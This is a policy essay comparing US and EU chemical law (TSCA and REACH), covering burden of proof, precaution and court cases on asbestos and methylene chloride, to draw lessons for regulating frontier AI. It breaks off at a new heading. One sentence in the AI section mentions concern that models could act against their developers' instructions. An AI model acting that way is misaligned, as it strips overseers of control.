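# Incremental and comprehensive regulation of frontier AI: lessons from US and EU chemical law

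## Two ways of regulating chemicals, and the question they raise for AI

The United States regulates industrial chemicals, such as solvents, dyes, flame retardants and the ingredients of plastics, under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which Congress passed in 1976 and substantially amended in 2016. For chemicals already on sale, the government studies one substance at a time and restricts it if it finds the risk too great. In the European Union, a 2006 regulation called REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) requires companies to file safety data on almost every substance they make or import in quantity, whether or not anyone suspects it of harm. TSCA is mainly an incremental regime, which addresses products or hazards one at a time as evidence on each accumulates. REACH is mainly a comprehensive regime, which places duties on a whole class of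 products at once. Governments now face a similar choice over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

### Many chemicals, few tests

Both laws respond to the same problem. Industry put chemicals on the market much faster than anyone studied them. According to the European Commission's *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001), the white paper that led to REACH, world production grew from 1 million tonnes in 1930 to 400 million by about 2000. Europe's 1981 inventory listed 100,106 substances, and the Commission estimated that some 30,000 of them were still on the market in volumes above one tonne. Governments had selected about 140 for a comprehensive risk assessment and had finished only a small number. The United States had a shorter list but similarly little information about the chemicals on it. Some 62,000 were in commerce when EPA compiled its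 first inventory in the late 1970s, and companies could go on selling them without any review.

The Commission cited asbestos (lung cancer), benzene (leukaemia) and the pesticide DDT (failed reproduction in birds) as cases where governments acted only after the damage, because nobody knew of the harm before the substances were in wide use. For asbestos, this is at best half of the explanation. Bergeson and Engler (2026), who work at a law firm that advises chemical companies, point out in *TSCA Chemical Safety* that people knew asbestos was extremely toxic long before 1976, and the US government still failed to ban most of it. Regulation therefore has to address both ignorance of harm and failure to act on known harm, and a law that fixes one of these problems may not fix the other.

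### How TSCA came about

In 1971 the Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the US president, urged Congress to pass a law on toxic substances. Federal law at the time mostly dealt with chemicals after they had become pollutants in air, water or waste. Bills to change this stalled for five years, largely over how much screening a chemical should undergo before production. A series of disasters ended the deadlock, including contamination from the pesticide Kepone at Hopewell, Virginia, and from a flame retardant that got into farm products in Michigan. President Gerald Ford signed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) on 11 October 1976.

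The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers the law, which excludes pesticides, food, drugs, cosmetics, tobacco and nuclear material because other statutes cover them. A company that wants to make a new chemical must first notify EPA, which may restrict or ban it. Chemicals already in commerce were grandfathered, meaning they stayed on the market without a review. To restrict one of those, EPA must find that it presents an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. The word "unreasonable" matters because the U.S. Congress, in the *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1976), told EPA to consider the economic and social impact of its actions and not to "impede unduly" technological innovation. Congress also declared that manufacturers and processors should be responsible for developing safety data, but it did not generally require them to test chemicals already on sale. A company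 had to test those only if EPA first made certain findings and wrote a rule.

EPA had wide powers over existing chemicals but hardly any obligation to use them. After a federal court overturned most of its asbestos ban in 1991, many people concluded that it was unable to use those powers. The 2016 amendments, named after Senator Frank Lautenberg, required EPA to work through the existing chemicals and reach a decision on every new one, and let it demand tests by direct order.

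Pasquier (2022), a former chemical company lawyer, gives the European Union much of the credit for Congress acting after forty years. In the dissertation *Europe's "REACH" for Leadership in Global Governance*, Pasquier argues that EU rules had become the standard that international firms met anyway. Bergeson and Engler agree that REACH was a major impetus, but they attribute industry's change of position more to the growing number of state laws, which made a single national standard look attractive. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since California modelled part of its own law on REACH.

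### How REACH came about

Before Europe adopted REACH, its comprehensive regime, it had four main laws on chemicals, the oldest from 1967. They distinguished between new and existing substances in much the same way as TSCA. A company had to test a new substance before selling more than 10 kilograms of it. Existing substances, which made up over 99% of the volume on the market, faced no such requirement. The European Commission concluded that this arrangement discouraged innovation, including the development of safer chemicals, because only new substances carried the cost of testing.

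It also described how authorities could require tests on an existing substance only after proving that it might present a serious risk, which they could almost never do without test results. TSCA as Congress wrote it in 1976 created a similar problem but allowed an exception. EPA could order tests if it found that a chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" and that data were lacking. It could also order them without finding such a risk if companies made the chemical in substantial quantities and enough of it reached people or the environment.

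The Commission reviewed the four laws in 1998 and published its white paper in February 2001. The Parliament and the Council, the EU's two lawmaking bodies, adopted REACH in December 2006, and it took effect in June 2007. Industry and the US government opposed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Regulation in the European Union* (2010) describes the result as a set of compromises that reduced the regulatory burden on new chemicals, increased it on old ones, and moved responsibility for safety assessment from government to industry. REACH replaced the older laws' rules on testing, assessment and restriction, while a separate regulation covers classification and labelling.

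The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in Helsinki carries out the central regulatory tasks under REACH. According to the European Commission's *REACH Regulation* page, any company that makes or imports more than one tonne of a substance a year must register it with ECHA, identify its risks and explain how it manages them. Companies must provide more data for larger tonnages. ECHA does not certify that a substance is safe when it is registered. ECHA and the member states then evaluate some of the information. For listed "substances of very high concern", a company needs authorisation, which is permission for a specific use that REACH otherwise bans. The EU can also impose a restriction, which bans or limits a substance that poses an unacceptable risk.

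Neither law is about to change much. In April 2026 the Commission dropped a revision of REACH that it had promised since 2020. The National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) recounts that the Commission's scrutiny board had rejected a first draft the previous September. Smaller changes to the technical annexes will go ahead instead. In the US, both chambers of Congress held hearings on draft amendments to TSCA early in 2026, then put the amendments off as the elections approached. Bergeson (2026), in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, reports that Congress only extended EPA's power to charge companies fees, until 11 December 2026. Aidala (2026), in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought that Congress might extend the fees again before the new Congress sits, but that anything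 more substantive was unlikely.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

Arguments about the two laws often confuse hazard, exposure and risk. Hazard is the harm a substance can do. Exposure is how much of it reaches people or the environment, for how long and by what route. Risk is how likely and how large the harm is, given both the hazard and the exposure.

Benzene's hazard is that it causes leukaemia, and this is true wherever the benzene is. Its risk depends on exposure, so the risk is close to zero when benzene is sealed inside a refinery pipe. In an invented example, the added chance of leukaemia is proportional to the dose, at 1 in 100,000 for each unit of benzene a person breathes over a lifetime. If 200 factory workers breathe ten units each, each worker has an added risk of 1 in 10,000, and the expected number of cases among them is 0.02. If five million people in a nearby city breathe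 half a unit each from traffic fumes, each person's added risk is only 1 in 200,000, but the expected number of cases is 25.

The worker's individual risk is twenty times greater, but nearly all the illness will occur in the city. Toxicology can provide these figures but can't determine which risk is unreasonable. That is one reason a legal test based on "unreasonable risk" causes so much dispute. The calculation also requires exposure data, which regulators often lack. In 2001 the Commission complained that the industrial customers who used the chemicals had no duty to tell anyone how they used them.

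Bergeson and Engler call TSCA "risk-based" and REACH "hazard-based". This is partly right, since a substance can get onto the EU's list of substances of very high concern because of its properties alone, but it oversimplifies REACH as a whole, which also considers exposure and risk. The tonnage bands are a crude measure of likely exposure, restrictions depend on a finding of unacceptable risk, and exposure counts again when a company applies for authorisation. According to *Chemical Regulation*, a 2007 comparison of the two laws by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, a company can generally obtain authorisation by showing that it can adequately control the risk.

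### Burden of proof, standard of proof and precaution

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is insufficient. Suppose there are only a few studies of a solvent and their results conflict. If EPA wants to restrict it as an existing chemical under TSCA, the burden is on EPA, so the solvent stays on sale. With the same evidence, if the solvent is on the EU's authorisation list, the use has to stop because the burden is on the company.

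The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for a party to meet its burden. It can vary even when the same party bears the burden. Under the 1976 law, EPA had to show only that a chemical "may" present an unreasonable risk to order tests, but had to show that it did present one to restrict it. If EPA's scientists estimated a 30% chance that a solvent was causing leukaemia at workplace doses, that would plausibly meet the lower standard but not the higher one.

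The precautionary principle holds that a lack of full scientific certainty does not by itself justify postponing protective measures. The European Union's consolidated text of REACH (2025) names it in Article 1 as a basis for the whole regulation, alongside the principle that companies must ensure that their substances do no harm. Under the Commission's 2001 formulation, the precautionary principle applies only when there is reliable scientific evidence that a substance may do harm, but the nature or size of the harm remains uncertain. It does not determine which measure to take, so two officials who endorse it can still disagree about whether a suspect chemical needs a warning label or a ban.

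### Two separate questions

Legislators can decide separately what a regime covers and what triggers protective action. The regime can deal with products one at a time or with the whole class, and it can require someone to show a risk first or treat uncertainty as enough. All four combinations exist in chemical law. People often describe the American approach as "wait for proof, one chemical at a time" and the European one as "precaution for everything", but each phrase combines a choice about coverage with a choice about the trigger.

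| | Action only after a shown risk | Action possible under uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| One product at a time | TSCA, existing chemicals: EPA restricts a substance once it has found an unreasonable risk | REACH authorisation: the EU lists a substance for its hazardous properties, and companies must then justify each use |
| Whole class at once | REACH registration: companies file data on every substance above one tonne and may sell it unless the EU finds an unacceptable risk | TSCA, new chemicals since 2016: EPA reviews each one before sale and restricts it if the information is too thin to judge |

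Universal registration, in the bottom left cell, is only weakly precautionary. People misread this cell most often because such broad coverage looks like precaution. Suppose the required tests on a dye give an ambiguous result for harm to fish. The company reports the result, describes how it handles the dye, and carries on selling. Failing to file the required information can keep the dye off the market, but a worrying test result can't do so until an authority takes further action.

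The bottom right cell also fits poorly with the usual story, since at least on paper the United States treats new chemicals more cautiously than REACH registration does. This has limited importance, because new chemicals are a small share of the chemicals on the market, and most of the practical difference between the laws comes from how they treat existing ones.

### Why frontier AI poses the same choice

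Frontier AI models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. People worry that they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or act against their developers' instructions. Much of the evidence about these risks comes from evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves. The developer is usually best placed to run them, much as a chemical company knows its product better than the regulator does.

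The terms "hazard" and "exposure" from chemical regulation apply fairly well to AI. A model's dangerous abilities are the hazard, and exposure depends on who can use the model and what safeguards are in place. A government could legislate on one danger at a time as evidence of each builds up, or it could put duties on every model above some level of capability. Either way, it must decide whether a regulator has to show that a model is dangerous before blocking it or the developer has to show that it is safe enough to release.

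The obvious difficulty with the comparison is that developers replace frontier models within months, while a chemical stays the same. A sound study of benzene from 1976 still applies to benzene today. With substances that don't change, REACH could give companies until 2018, eleven years after it took effect, to register the last of the existing ones. A new frontier model may have abilities that nobody thought to test for in its predecessor.

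## What the US regulator must prove before it can restrict a chemical

Section 6 of TSCA lets EPA restrict chemicals that are already on sale. EPA has always carried the burden of proof under this section, but the 2016 amendments changed what it must prove and when it considers cost.

### Section 6 as Congress wrote it in 1976

The 1976 text required EPA to find a "reasonable basis to conclude" that a chemical presented, or would present, an unreasonable risk. To make that finding, EPA had to weigh the harm to health and the environment against the chemical's benefits, the availability of substitutes and the economic effects of the rule it was considering. EPA could therefore find a cancer risk reasonable in a product with no replacement, even if it would find the same risk unreasonable in a product that buyers could easily do without.

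EPA then had to choose from the measures listed in Section 6, which ran from most to least severe: an outright ban, caps on quantity, bans on particular uses, warning labels, record-keeping and notices for customers. It had to use "the least burdensome requirements" that would protect people adequately.

Anyone affected by the rule could then ask a federal appeals court to review it. The court had to set the rule aside unless "substantial evidence" supported it, meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. EPA could meet this test even if the evidence could also reasonably support the opposite conclusion. The test was still stricter than the usual one for federal rules, under which an agency loses only if its decision was "arbitrary and capricious".

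Suppose a degreasing solvent gives workers a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 1,000, and EPA regards anything below 1 in 10,000 as acceptable. Warning labels would cut the risk to 1 in 2,000. Better ventilation would cut it to 1 in 12,000 and cost $10 million. A ban would cut it to zero and cost $60 million. Under the 1976 law, EPA had to choose ventilation. To ban the solvent instead, it had to show that ventilation would not be enough. If it had never estimated what ventilation could achieve, it would lose in court, even though nobody doubted that the solvent caused cancer. This is roughly what happened with asbestos.

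### The asbestos ban of 1989

EPA began work on asbestos in 1979. A panel it appointed reviewed more than a hundred studies, and the agency concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In January 1986 EPA announced that asbestos posed an unreasonable risk and proposed several ways to ban it or phase it out. The final rule, three years later, prohibited almost all asbestos products in three stages. The first stage, in 1990, covered flooring, roofing felt, clothing and any new uses. The second was to cover most brakes in 1993, and the third was to cover pipes, shingles, coatings and the remaining brakes in 1996.

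EPA estimated that the ban would save 202 lives by the year 2000, or 148 if it discounted future lives the way economists discount future money. The ban would cost $450 million to $800 million, depending on the price of substitutes, or an average of roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved.

Industry challenged the asbestos ban in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and won in October 1991. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, the court accepted that asbestos was dangerous but overturned the ban because of what EPA had failed to compare, count and disclose.

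The court's main objection concerned the "least burdensome" requirement. EPA had compared only two cases, no further regulation under TSCA and no asbestos manufacturing. It did consider five versions of a ban, but they differed only in their dates. EPA reasoned that no level of exposure was known to be safe, so any lesser measure would leave some risk. The judges replied that Congress had not asked for zero risk. In their reading, EPA had to start with the mildest measure, work out its costs and benefits, and move to a stricter one only after showing that each milder one would fall short. EPA had also refused to compare the ban with workplaces that used the best available controls, which made the ban look more beneficial than it was.

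A second set of objections concerned substitutes. Builders would replace asbestos pipe with iron or PVC pipe, and EPA conceded that making either might cause about as much cancer. In a separate proceeding, it had estimated that PVC plants could be causing up to twenty deaths a year. A study EPA commissioned from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers found that safe substitutes for asbestos brakes might not be available for older cars designed around asbestos, but EPA did not estimate how many people would die in crashes as a result. The court did not require EPA to seek out and test every substitute. But once someone produced credible evidence that a substitute was dangerous, EPA had to take it into account, because the judges gave deaths the same weight whatever their cause.

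Some products had no substitute. EPA argued that companies would invent one, and that if they didn't, they could apply for a waiver. This was in effect a small version of REACH's authorisation system, because a company had to persuade EPA that it deserved a waiver. The court rejected EPA's argument, holding that TSCA did not allow it to shift the burden of proof to companies.

The court also went through EPA's arithmetic. EPA had discounted lives from the date of exposure to asbestos, though the resulting cancers appear decades later. It had counted high exposure twice, once in calculating the harm and again as a separate reason for the ban. And it had stopped counting after thirteen years and described all later lives saved as "unquantified benefits". The judges compared the costs of individual products with the lives EPA did count:

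| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost of the ban | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | about 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |

Finally, EPA had changed part of its method after the public hearings closed. Where it had no exposure measurements for a product, it used figures from similar activities. This raised its estimate of lives saved from 120 to 168 (at a 3% discount rate) and accounted for almost 80% of the estimated benefits for gaskets. The court held that EPA should have let the public comment on the change. It also criticised EPA for not allowing cross-examination of all its witnesses, though it would not have overturned the rule for that alone.

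The judges upheld EPA's decisions to deal with asbestos across many industries under one law and to treat all types of asbestos as equally dangerous. The only parts of the ban they left in place were those on future uses of asbestos and on products that companies had stopped making before the rule came out in July 1989.

Some of the criticism is hard to dispute, since a regulator should know whether replacement brake linings work before it bans the existing ones. The ruling is weaker on the thirteen-year limit. Asbestos takes decades to kill, so the limit left out much of the ban's benefit and EPA's figures understated it. The court acknowledged that the true benefits were unknown, but still relied on the understated figures to show that the costs were absurd.

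The cost per life saved also varied widely between products. The bans on pipe, shingles, coatings and paper products accounted for $200 million to $450 million of the total cost and would have saved about seven lives. The rest of the rule would have saved at least 140 lives at roughly $2 million each, most of them through the ban on brakes. The judges said they would have been "tempted to uphold" the brake ban if the only dispute had been over EPA's figures. A narrower rule with a proper study of brake safety might well have survived.

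According to Rothschild (2024) in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review*, EPA stopped seeking bans under TSCA after the court sent back its asbestos rule, and people long considered the law a dead letter. The court had given fairly detailed instructions for revising the rule, but following them meant estimating the costs and benefits of every milder measure for every product. EPA had spent ten years on asbestos, which was probably the best-studied toxic substance in commerce, and few other chemicals would have had as much evidence.

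The standard of proof for each fact was fairly low in this case, since substantial evidence can be less than half of the evidence. EPA lost because it had so many facts to prove. It had to show how dangerous the chemical was, what the rule would cost, that each milder option would fail and, where challengers raised the point, that substitutes were safe. A gap in any one of these could undo the rule.

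### What Congress changed in 2016

Under the amended section 6, EPA works in three stages: prioritization, risk evaluation, and regulation. It first sorts chemicals into high and low priority. A chemical is high priority if it "may present" an unreasonable risk because of a potential hazard and a potential route of exposure, and EPA has nine to twelve months to decide. EPA must keep evaluations of at least twenty high-priority chemicals under way, so it can no longer leave its section 6 power unused.

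In the second stage, the risk evaluation, EPA decides whether the chemical presents an unreasonable risk under its "conditions of use", meaning the ways people make, handle, use and dispose of it, or foreseeably will. EPA must finish the evaluation within three years, or three and a half with an extension. It must consider groups who are more exposed or more vulnerable, such as workers or pregnant women, but it cannot consider cost at this stage.

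If EPA finds that a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, it must propose a rule within a year and finish it within two, though it can extend these deadlines by up to two years in total. The rule must restrict the chemical "to the extent necessary" to remove the unreasonable risk. EPA must consider costs and benefits as far as practicable when choosing restrictions, and it can exempt critical uses for a limited time.

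| | 1976 text | Since 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Must EPA examine existing chemicals? | No | Yes, on a schedule |
| Does cost affect whether a risk is unreasonable? | Yes | No |
| Which measure may EPA choose? | The least burdensome one that protects adequately | What is necessary to remove the unreasonable risk |
| Deadline for a rule after a finding | None | Two years, or four with extensions |
| Who has the burden of proof? | EPA | EPA |
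| What must EPA show in court? | Substantial evidence | Substantial evidence |

The US Congress deleted the phrase "least burdensome", which had been the main reason the asbestos ban was overturned. It kept the substantial-evidence test and the words "to the extent necessary", which came just before the deleted phrase in the 1976 text. It also added a duty to use the best available science.

In the solvent example, the new law makes the first step much easier, because a risk of 1 in 1,000 is unreasonable whatever it costs to fix. The second step changes less. EPA no longer has to work through the whole list of measures, starting with the mildest, but it still has to explain why a measure milder than a ban wouldn't be enough. A company could argue that a ban goes further than necessary because ventilation would reduce the risk to a level EPA accepts. EPA would have to respond with evidence,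 for instance that small workshops don't maintain their ventilation.

### The new asbestos ban

In March 2024, more than thirty years after its defeat, EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that US companies still imported. The ban covers diaphragms in chlorine plants, sheet gaskets, brake blocks for oilfield equipment, replacement car brakes and some other gaskets (Gelman 2026, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*). Companies have between a few months and several years to stop, depending on the use. The rule does not cover asbestos already in buildings.

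The challenges went to the Fifth Circuit again. Industry associations argued that the ban went too far in chlorine and chemical production. The United Steelworkers objected that EPA had protected workers in titanium dioxide plants during the phase-out but not other chemical workers. Public health groups and firefighters' unions wanted EPA to ban more types and uses of asbestos.

On 19 November 2026, in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, the Fifth Circuit dismissed all of these challenges for lack of standing, without deciding whether the ban was lawful. Anyone who sues in a US federal court must show an actual or imminent injury that the court could put right. EPA had not raised the issue, but the judges did so themselves a few days before the hearing.

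The industry associations wrote almost nothing about standing and did not show which affected companies were their members. The union described thousands of exposed workers without naming one. The firefighters cited data showing that their profession has twice the usual rate of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, but the judges considered their claim of future harm too vague. All the groups offered more evidence after the hearing, and the court rejected it as too late.

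The ban is in force, and Gelman notes that it is the first asbestos ban under TSCA to survive an appeal. But its survival does not show that the 2016 amendments solved the problem of 1991, because the judges did not rule on the ban itself. They probably would have had to if Olin, a company that the ban regulated directly, had not withdrawn from the case in May 2026. Two months earlier, a different panel of the same court had shown how such a ruling might go.

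### Methylene chloride

Methylene chloride is a solvent that strips paint very well and can cause cancer. EPA finished evaluating it in June 2020, under the first Trump administration. The agency examined 53 conditions of use and found an unreasonable risk to health in 47 of them (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). In November 2022, under President Biden, EPA replaced these separate determinations with a single finding that the chemical as a whole presents an unreasonable risk.

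The restrictions followed in May 2024. EPA's *Methylene Chloride; Regulation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) described its task as restricting the solvent until it no longer presented an unreasonable risk. The rule banned 40 of the 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). Where those uses continued, workplace air could contain no more than 2 parts per million of the solvent averaged over an eight-hour day, and 16 over any fifteen minutes. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces generally, sets those limits at 25 and 125.

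Industry challenged the rule as too strict, while the Sierra Club, an environmental group, argued that it was too weak. On 15 September 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, the Fifth Circuit threw out both the rule and the risk finding it was based on, and rejected the Sierra Club's challenge.

The court first faulted EPA for judging the chemical as a whole. It read TSCA as requiring a decision on each condition of use, so EPA must tie its evidence of unreasonable risk to the particular use it wants to restrict. The court also held that the phrase "to the extent necessary" limits how strict EPA's restrictions can be. In its view, EPA had moved too close to blanket bans and near-zero limits without showing that each use needed them.

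The court was equally critical of EPA's evidence. It found that substantial evidence did not support EPA's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment, and that the assumption conflicted with OSHA's rules and EPA's own past practice. It was also not convinced that EPA had shown why its limits needed to be so much lower than OSHA's. In *The East Fork Decision*, Bergeson (2026) concludes from the ruling that EPA cannot play down or dismiss information in its own files without a strong justification.

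Assumptions about protective equipment can decide the result of an evaluation. In the 2020 assessment, EPA had made the opposite assumption for nearly thirty uses, that workers always wore respirators. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, calculated that this led EPA to downgrade 74% of its risk estimates for those uses. Neither assumption is believable for every workplace. The court was right to ask for evidence, but under TSCA, EPA loses when nobody has any.

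The comparison with OSHA is less convincing. OSHA may only set limits that industry can feasibly meet, so its limits reflect cost as well as danger. Since 2016, TSCA has forbidden EPA to consider cost when it decides whether a risk is unreasonable. If EPA must start from OSHA's limits and justify every departure from them, cost will have some indirect influence on that decision despite the ban.

EPA must decide again, use by use, whether methylene chloride presents an unreasonable risk. It needs evidence of how workers protect themselves, and it must match any new restriction to the risk it finds in that use. In the meantime, companies do not have to follow the bans or exposure limits in the 2024 rule. EPA can build on its 2020 evaluation, in which it judged uses separately and found unreasonable risk in more of them than the 2024 rule banned. If EPA had kept those separate findings, it would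 have avoided the court's first objection, but not the objections about protective equipment and exposure limits.

### One finding or fifty-three

Section 6 requires EPA to determine whether "a chemical substance" presents an unreasonable risk "under the conditions of use". Supporters of a single finding for the chemical as a whole emphasize the first phrase, while supporters of separate findings for each use emphasize the second.

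The best argument for a single finding on the whole chemical is that people may be exposed to it from several sources. Suppose, for illustration, that the acceptable daily dose of a solvent is 1 unit, and a worker gets 0.5 units from degreasing metal, 0.4 from glue and 0.3 from paint remover. Each dose is below the limit, but the total is 1.2. An agency that judges each use separately might clear all three unless it adds up the exposures first. The argument for separate findings is that they are fairer and more precise. If one use out of fifty is dangerous, a finding against the whole chemical casts doubt on the other forty-nine and may tempt the agency to restrict them without much evidence. The Vermont Attorney General (2025), in a brief for several states in *East Fork*, defended evaluating the chemical as a whole. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* (2024)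 opposed it.

The states also cared because federal law generally prevents them from restricting any use of a chemical that EPA has formally cleared. EPA can clear many uses if it makes a separate finding for each, but it clears none if it makes a single finding that the chemical poses an unreasonable risk.

With each change of government, EPA has changed its position on whether to judge a chemical as a whole or use by use. The 2017 version of its framework rule, which sets out how it evaluates chemicals, allowed a separate finding for each use and let EPA leave some uses out. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that EPA could not ignore the continuing use and disposal of asbestos installed long ago. EPA then began to make a single finding for each of several chemicals, including methylene chloride (Bergeson & Campbell, *EPA Finds Methylene Chloride, as a Whole Chemical Substance,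 Presents an Unreasonable Risk*, 2022). A new framework rule in May 2024 made this the general practice, required EPA to cover all uses, and stopped it from assuming that workers wear protective equipment. In September 2025 EPA proposed to return to separate findings, choose more freely which uses to examine, and give more weight to the protection that workplaces already provide.

*East Fork* matters more than any of these versions on the question of separate verdicts, because EPA cannot change the statute's meaning through a framework rule. Judges have had to decide its meaning themselves since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies on ambiguous laws. Other appeals courts may still disagree with the Fifth Circuit.

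A House draft of January 2026 would have changed the statute so that EPA counted only hazards and exposures that are "more likely than not" to result in unreasonable risk. This test could exclude a great deal if EPA had to apply it to each hazard separately, even though its wording resembles the ordinary standard of proof in a civil case. Suppose a chemical might cause harm in three unrelated ways, and EPA's scientists put the chance of each at 40%. EPA would count none of them, although the chance that at least one is real is 78%. The size of the harm would also make no difference, since EPA would exclude a 40% chance of ten thousand deaths just as it would a 40% chance of ten.

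### The law, the judges, the money and the elections

The statute explains much of the US record, though perhaps less than its critics suppose. From 1976 to 2016 EPA had no duty to examine existing chemicals, and after 1991 it mostly gave up trying to ban them. Once Congress imposed duties and deadlines, EPA carried out evaluations and wrote new bans. Even the first Trump administration, which was not known for strict chemical regulation, found that nearly all uses of methylene chloride posed an unreasonable risk. Such duties seem to get an agency to act.

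When the Fifth Circuit ruled against EPA in 1991, it relied mainly on the phrase "least burdensome" in TSCA. In 2026, with that phrase gone, it reached a similar result through "to the extent necessary" and "substantial evidence", which appear in both versions of the law. Different judges might have read the same words more generously. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit sent back a rule on decaBDE, a flame retardant, because EPA had restricted too little. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend* (2026), EPA had not properly dealt with exposure through waste, wastewater and sewage sludge, and the existing rule stays in force while it reconsiders. The two cases are only partly comparable, because decaBDE belongs to a small group of long-lasting chemicals for which Congress told EPA to reduce exposure without a full risk evaluation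 first, so EPA had less to prove. Still, TSCA lets challengers file in any of the regional appeals courts, and the choice of court can matter a good deal.

Changes of administration also affected *East Fork*. In March 2025 EPA's new leadership was still defending the methylene chloride rule (Bloomberg Law, *Trump’s EPA Again Defends Ban of Most Methylene Chloride Uses*, 2025). In May it told the court that it would no longer defend two positions. The Environmental Law Institute (ELI), which tracks these cases, identifies them as the single finding for the whole chemical and the assumption about protective equipment. The court later ruled against EPA on both. It isn't clear that a full defence would have saved the rule. At the hearing in June 2025, Judge Edith Jones called it "a very, very, very stringent regulation" (Borst, *Judges grill Trump admin over ‘blurry’ defense of toxics rule*,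 2025). She was criticising parts of the rule that EPA was still defending.

The same administration has treated other chemicals differently. It considered reopening the chrysotile ban but dropped the idea in July 2025. It asked the Fifth Circuit to pause the lawsuit over the rule on perchloroethylene, a solvent and degreaser, while it revised the rule, including the exposure limit of 0.14 parts per million. Bloomberg Law's *Court Stays Perchloroethylene Case So EPA Can Revise Rule* (2025) reports that the court agreed in December 2025. A new administration can therefore change a restriction before any judge has ruled on it, which is a particular weakness when each restriction takes longer than a president's term to complete.

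Money is the hardest factor to measure. It probably did not decide the asbestos case, because EPA refused on principle to study milder measures that it thought inadequate. Money matters more after *East Fork*, because finding out what workers wear in dozens of trades means paying for surveys and site visits. The fees that EPA charges companies are meant to cover only about a quarter of the programme's costs.

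In December 2016, EPA chose methylene chloride as one of the first ten chemicals to evaluate under the amended law. It took three and a half years to evaluate the solvent and almost four more to write the rule. The lawsuit then took more than two years. EPA has to make its finding of risk again, ten years after it started.

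## What European law asks of companies and of regulators

People often say that REACH reverses the burden of proof, so that companies must show their chemicals are safe instead of regulators having to show that they are dangerous. Article 1 seems to support this with the sentence "Its provisions are underpinned by the precautionary principle." But Article 1 doesn't determine who loses when the evidence runs out. That depends on the procedure:

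| Procedure | Who must show what | Standard | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The company files the required data | A complete file | Sale continues |
| Evaluation | Authorities justify any demand for extra tests | A potential risk | The company must run the tests, usually while still selling |
| Listing for authorisation | Authorities identify a very hazardous property | Depends on the property; "probable serious effects" in case-by-case listings | The substance stays off the list |
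| Authorisation | The company shows adequate control, or that benefits outweigh risks and no suitable alternative exists | No more than negligible doubt about alternatives | The Commission must refuse |
| Restriction | Authorities show an unacceptable risk | A scientific assessment, but not certainty | Authorities may act if real harm remains likely enough; otherwise sale continues |

The common claim is therefore true of authorisation, which applies only to substances that authorities have already listed. For all other substances, REACH requires companies to supply information, but regulators must prove the case for a ban.

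### Registration and evaluation

ECHA has three weeks to check that a company's registration file is complete. Under Article 20, this check does not cover the quality or adequacy of the data. If ECHA raises no objection in that time, the company may start selling. Above ten tonnes a year, the company must also write a chemical safety report, in which it assesses the risks of its own product and decides how people should handle it.

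REACH calls this rule "no data, no market". The name is accurate, but the data don't have to be reassuring.

After registration, ECHA checks some of the files more closely. It can demand any missing standard data without showing a risk, because the company already had to provide them. National authorities also examine substances that worry them, and can seek tests beyond the standard list. ECHA's Board of Appeal, which hears companies' objections, has held that to require such tests, ECHA must show a potential risk, a need to clarify it, and a realistic chance that the test will lead to better protection. For example, if a routine study finds weak evidence that a solvent disrupts hormones in fish, that could justify an expensive study over several generations of fish, at the company's cost, but it would be nowhere near enough for a ban.

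### How authorisation works

A member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, first proposes that a substance is of very high concern. The main grounds are that it causes cancer, damages genes or harms reproduction, or that it persists in the environment and builds up in living things. Authorities can list other substances case by case if there is scientific evidence of "probable serious effects" that are equally worrying. They don't have to show that anyone is exposed to dangerous amounts. If the member states' experts don't all agree, the Commission decides.

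Identifying a substance does not by itself ban it. The Commission later moves some of the identified substances to the authorisation list and gives each a "sunset date", after which companies need permission to use it. The burden then falls on the companies, which can meet it in two ways.

One way for a company to get an authorisation under REACH is to show adequate control, which for health risks means keeping exposure below the level at which scientists expect harm. The Commission must then grant the authorisation. But companies can't show adequate control for the many carcinogens with no known safe level, and REACH doesn't allow this option for very persistent substances that accumulate in the body. In both cases, a company must instead show that the benefits to society outweigh the risks and that no suitable alternative exists. Even then the Commission may refuse, and any authorisation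 it grants is reviewed after a set period.

The EU courts have made this burden hard to meet. In 2016 the Commission authorised lead chromate pigments for uses such as road markings, and Sweden sued, arguing that safer alternatives were already on sale. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, annulled the authorisation in *Sweden v Commission* (2019). It held that the applicant must prove that no suitable alternative exists, and that the Commission cannot authorise a use if more than negligible doubt remains. The EU Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2021.

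### Chromium trioxide

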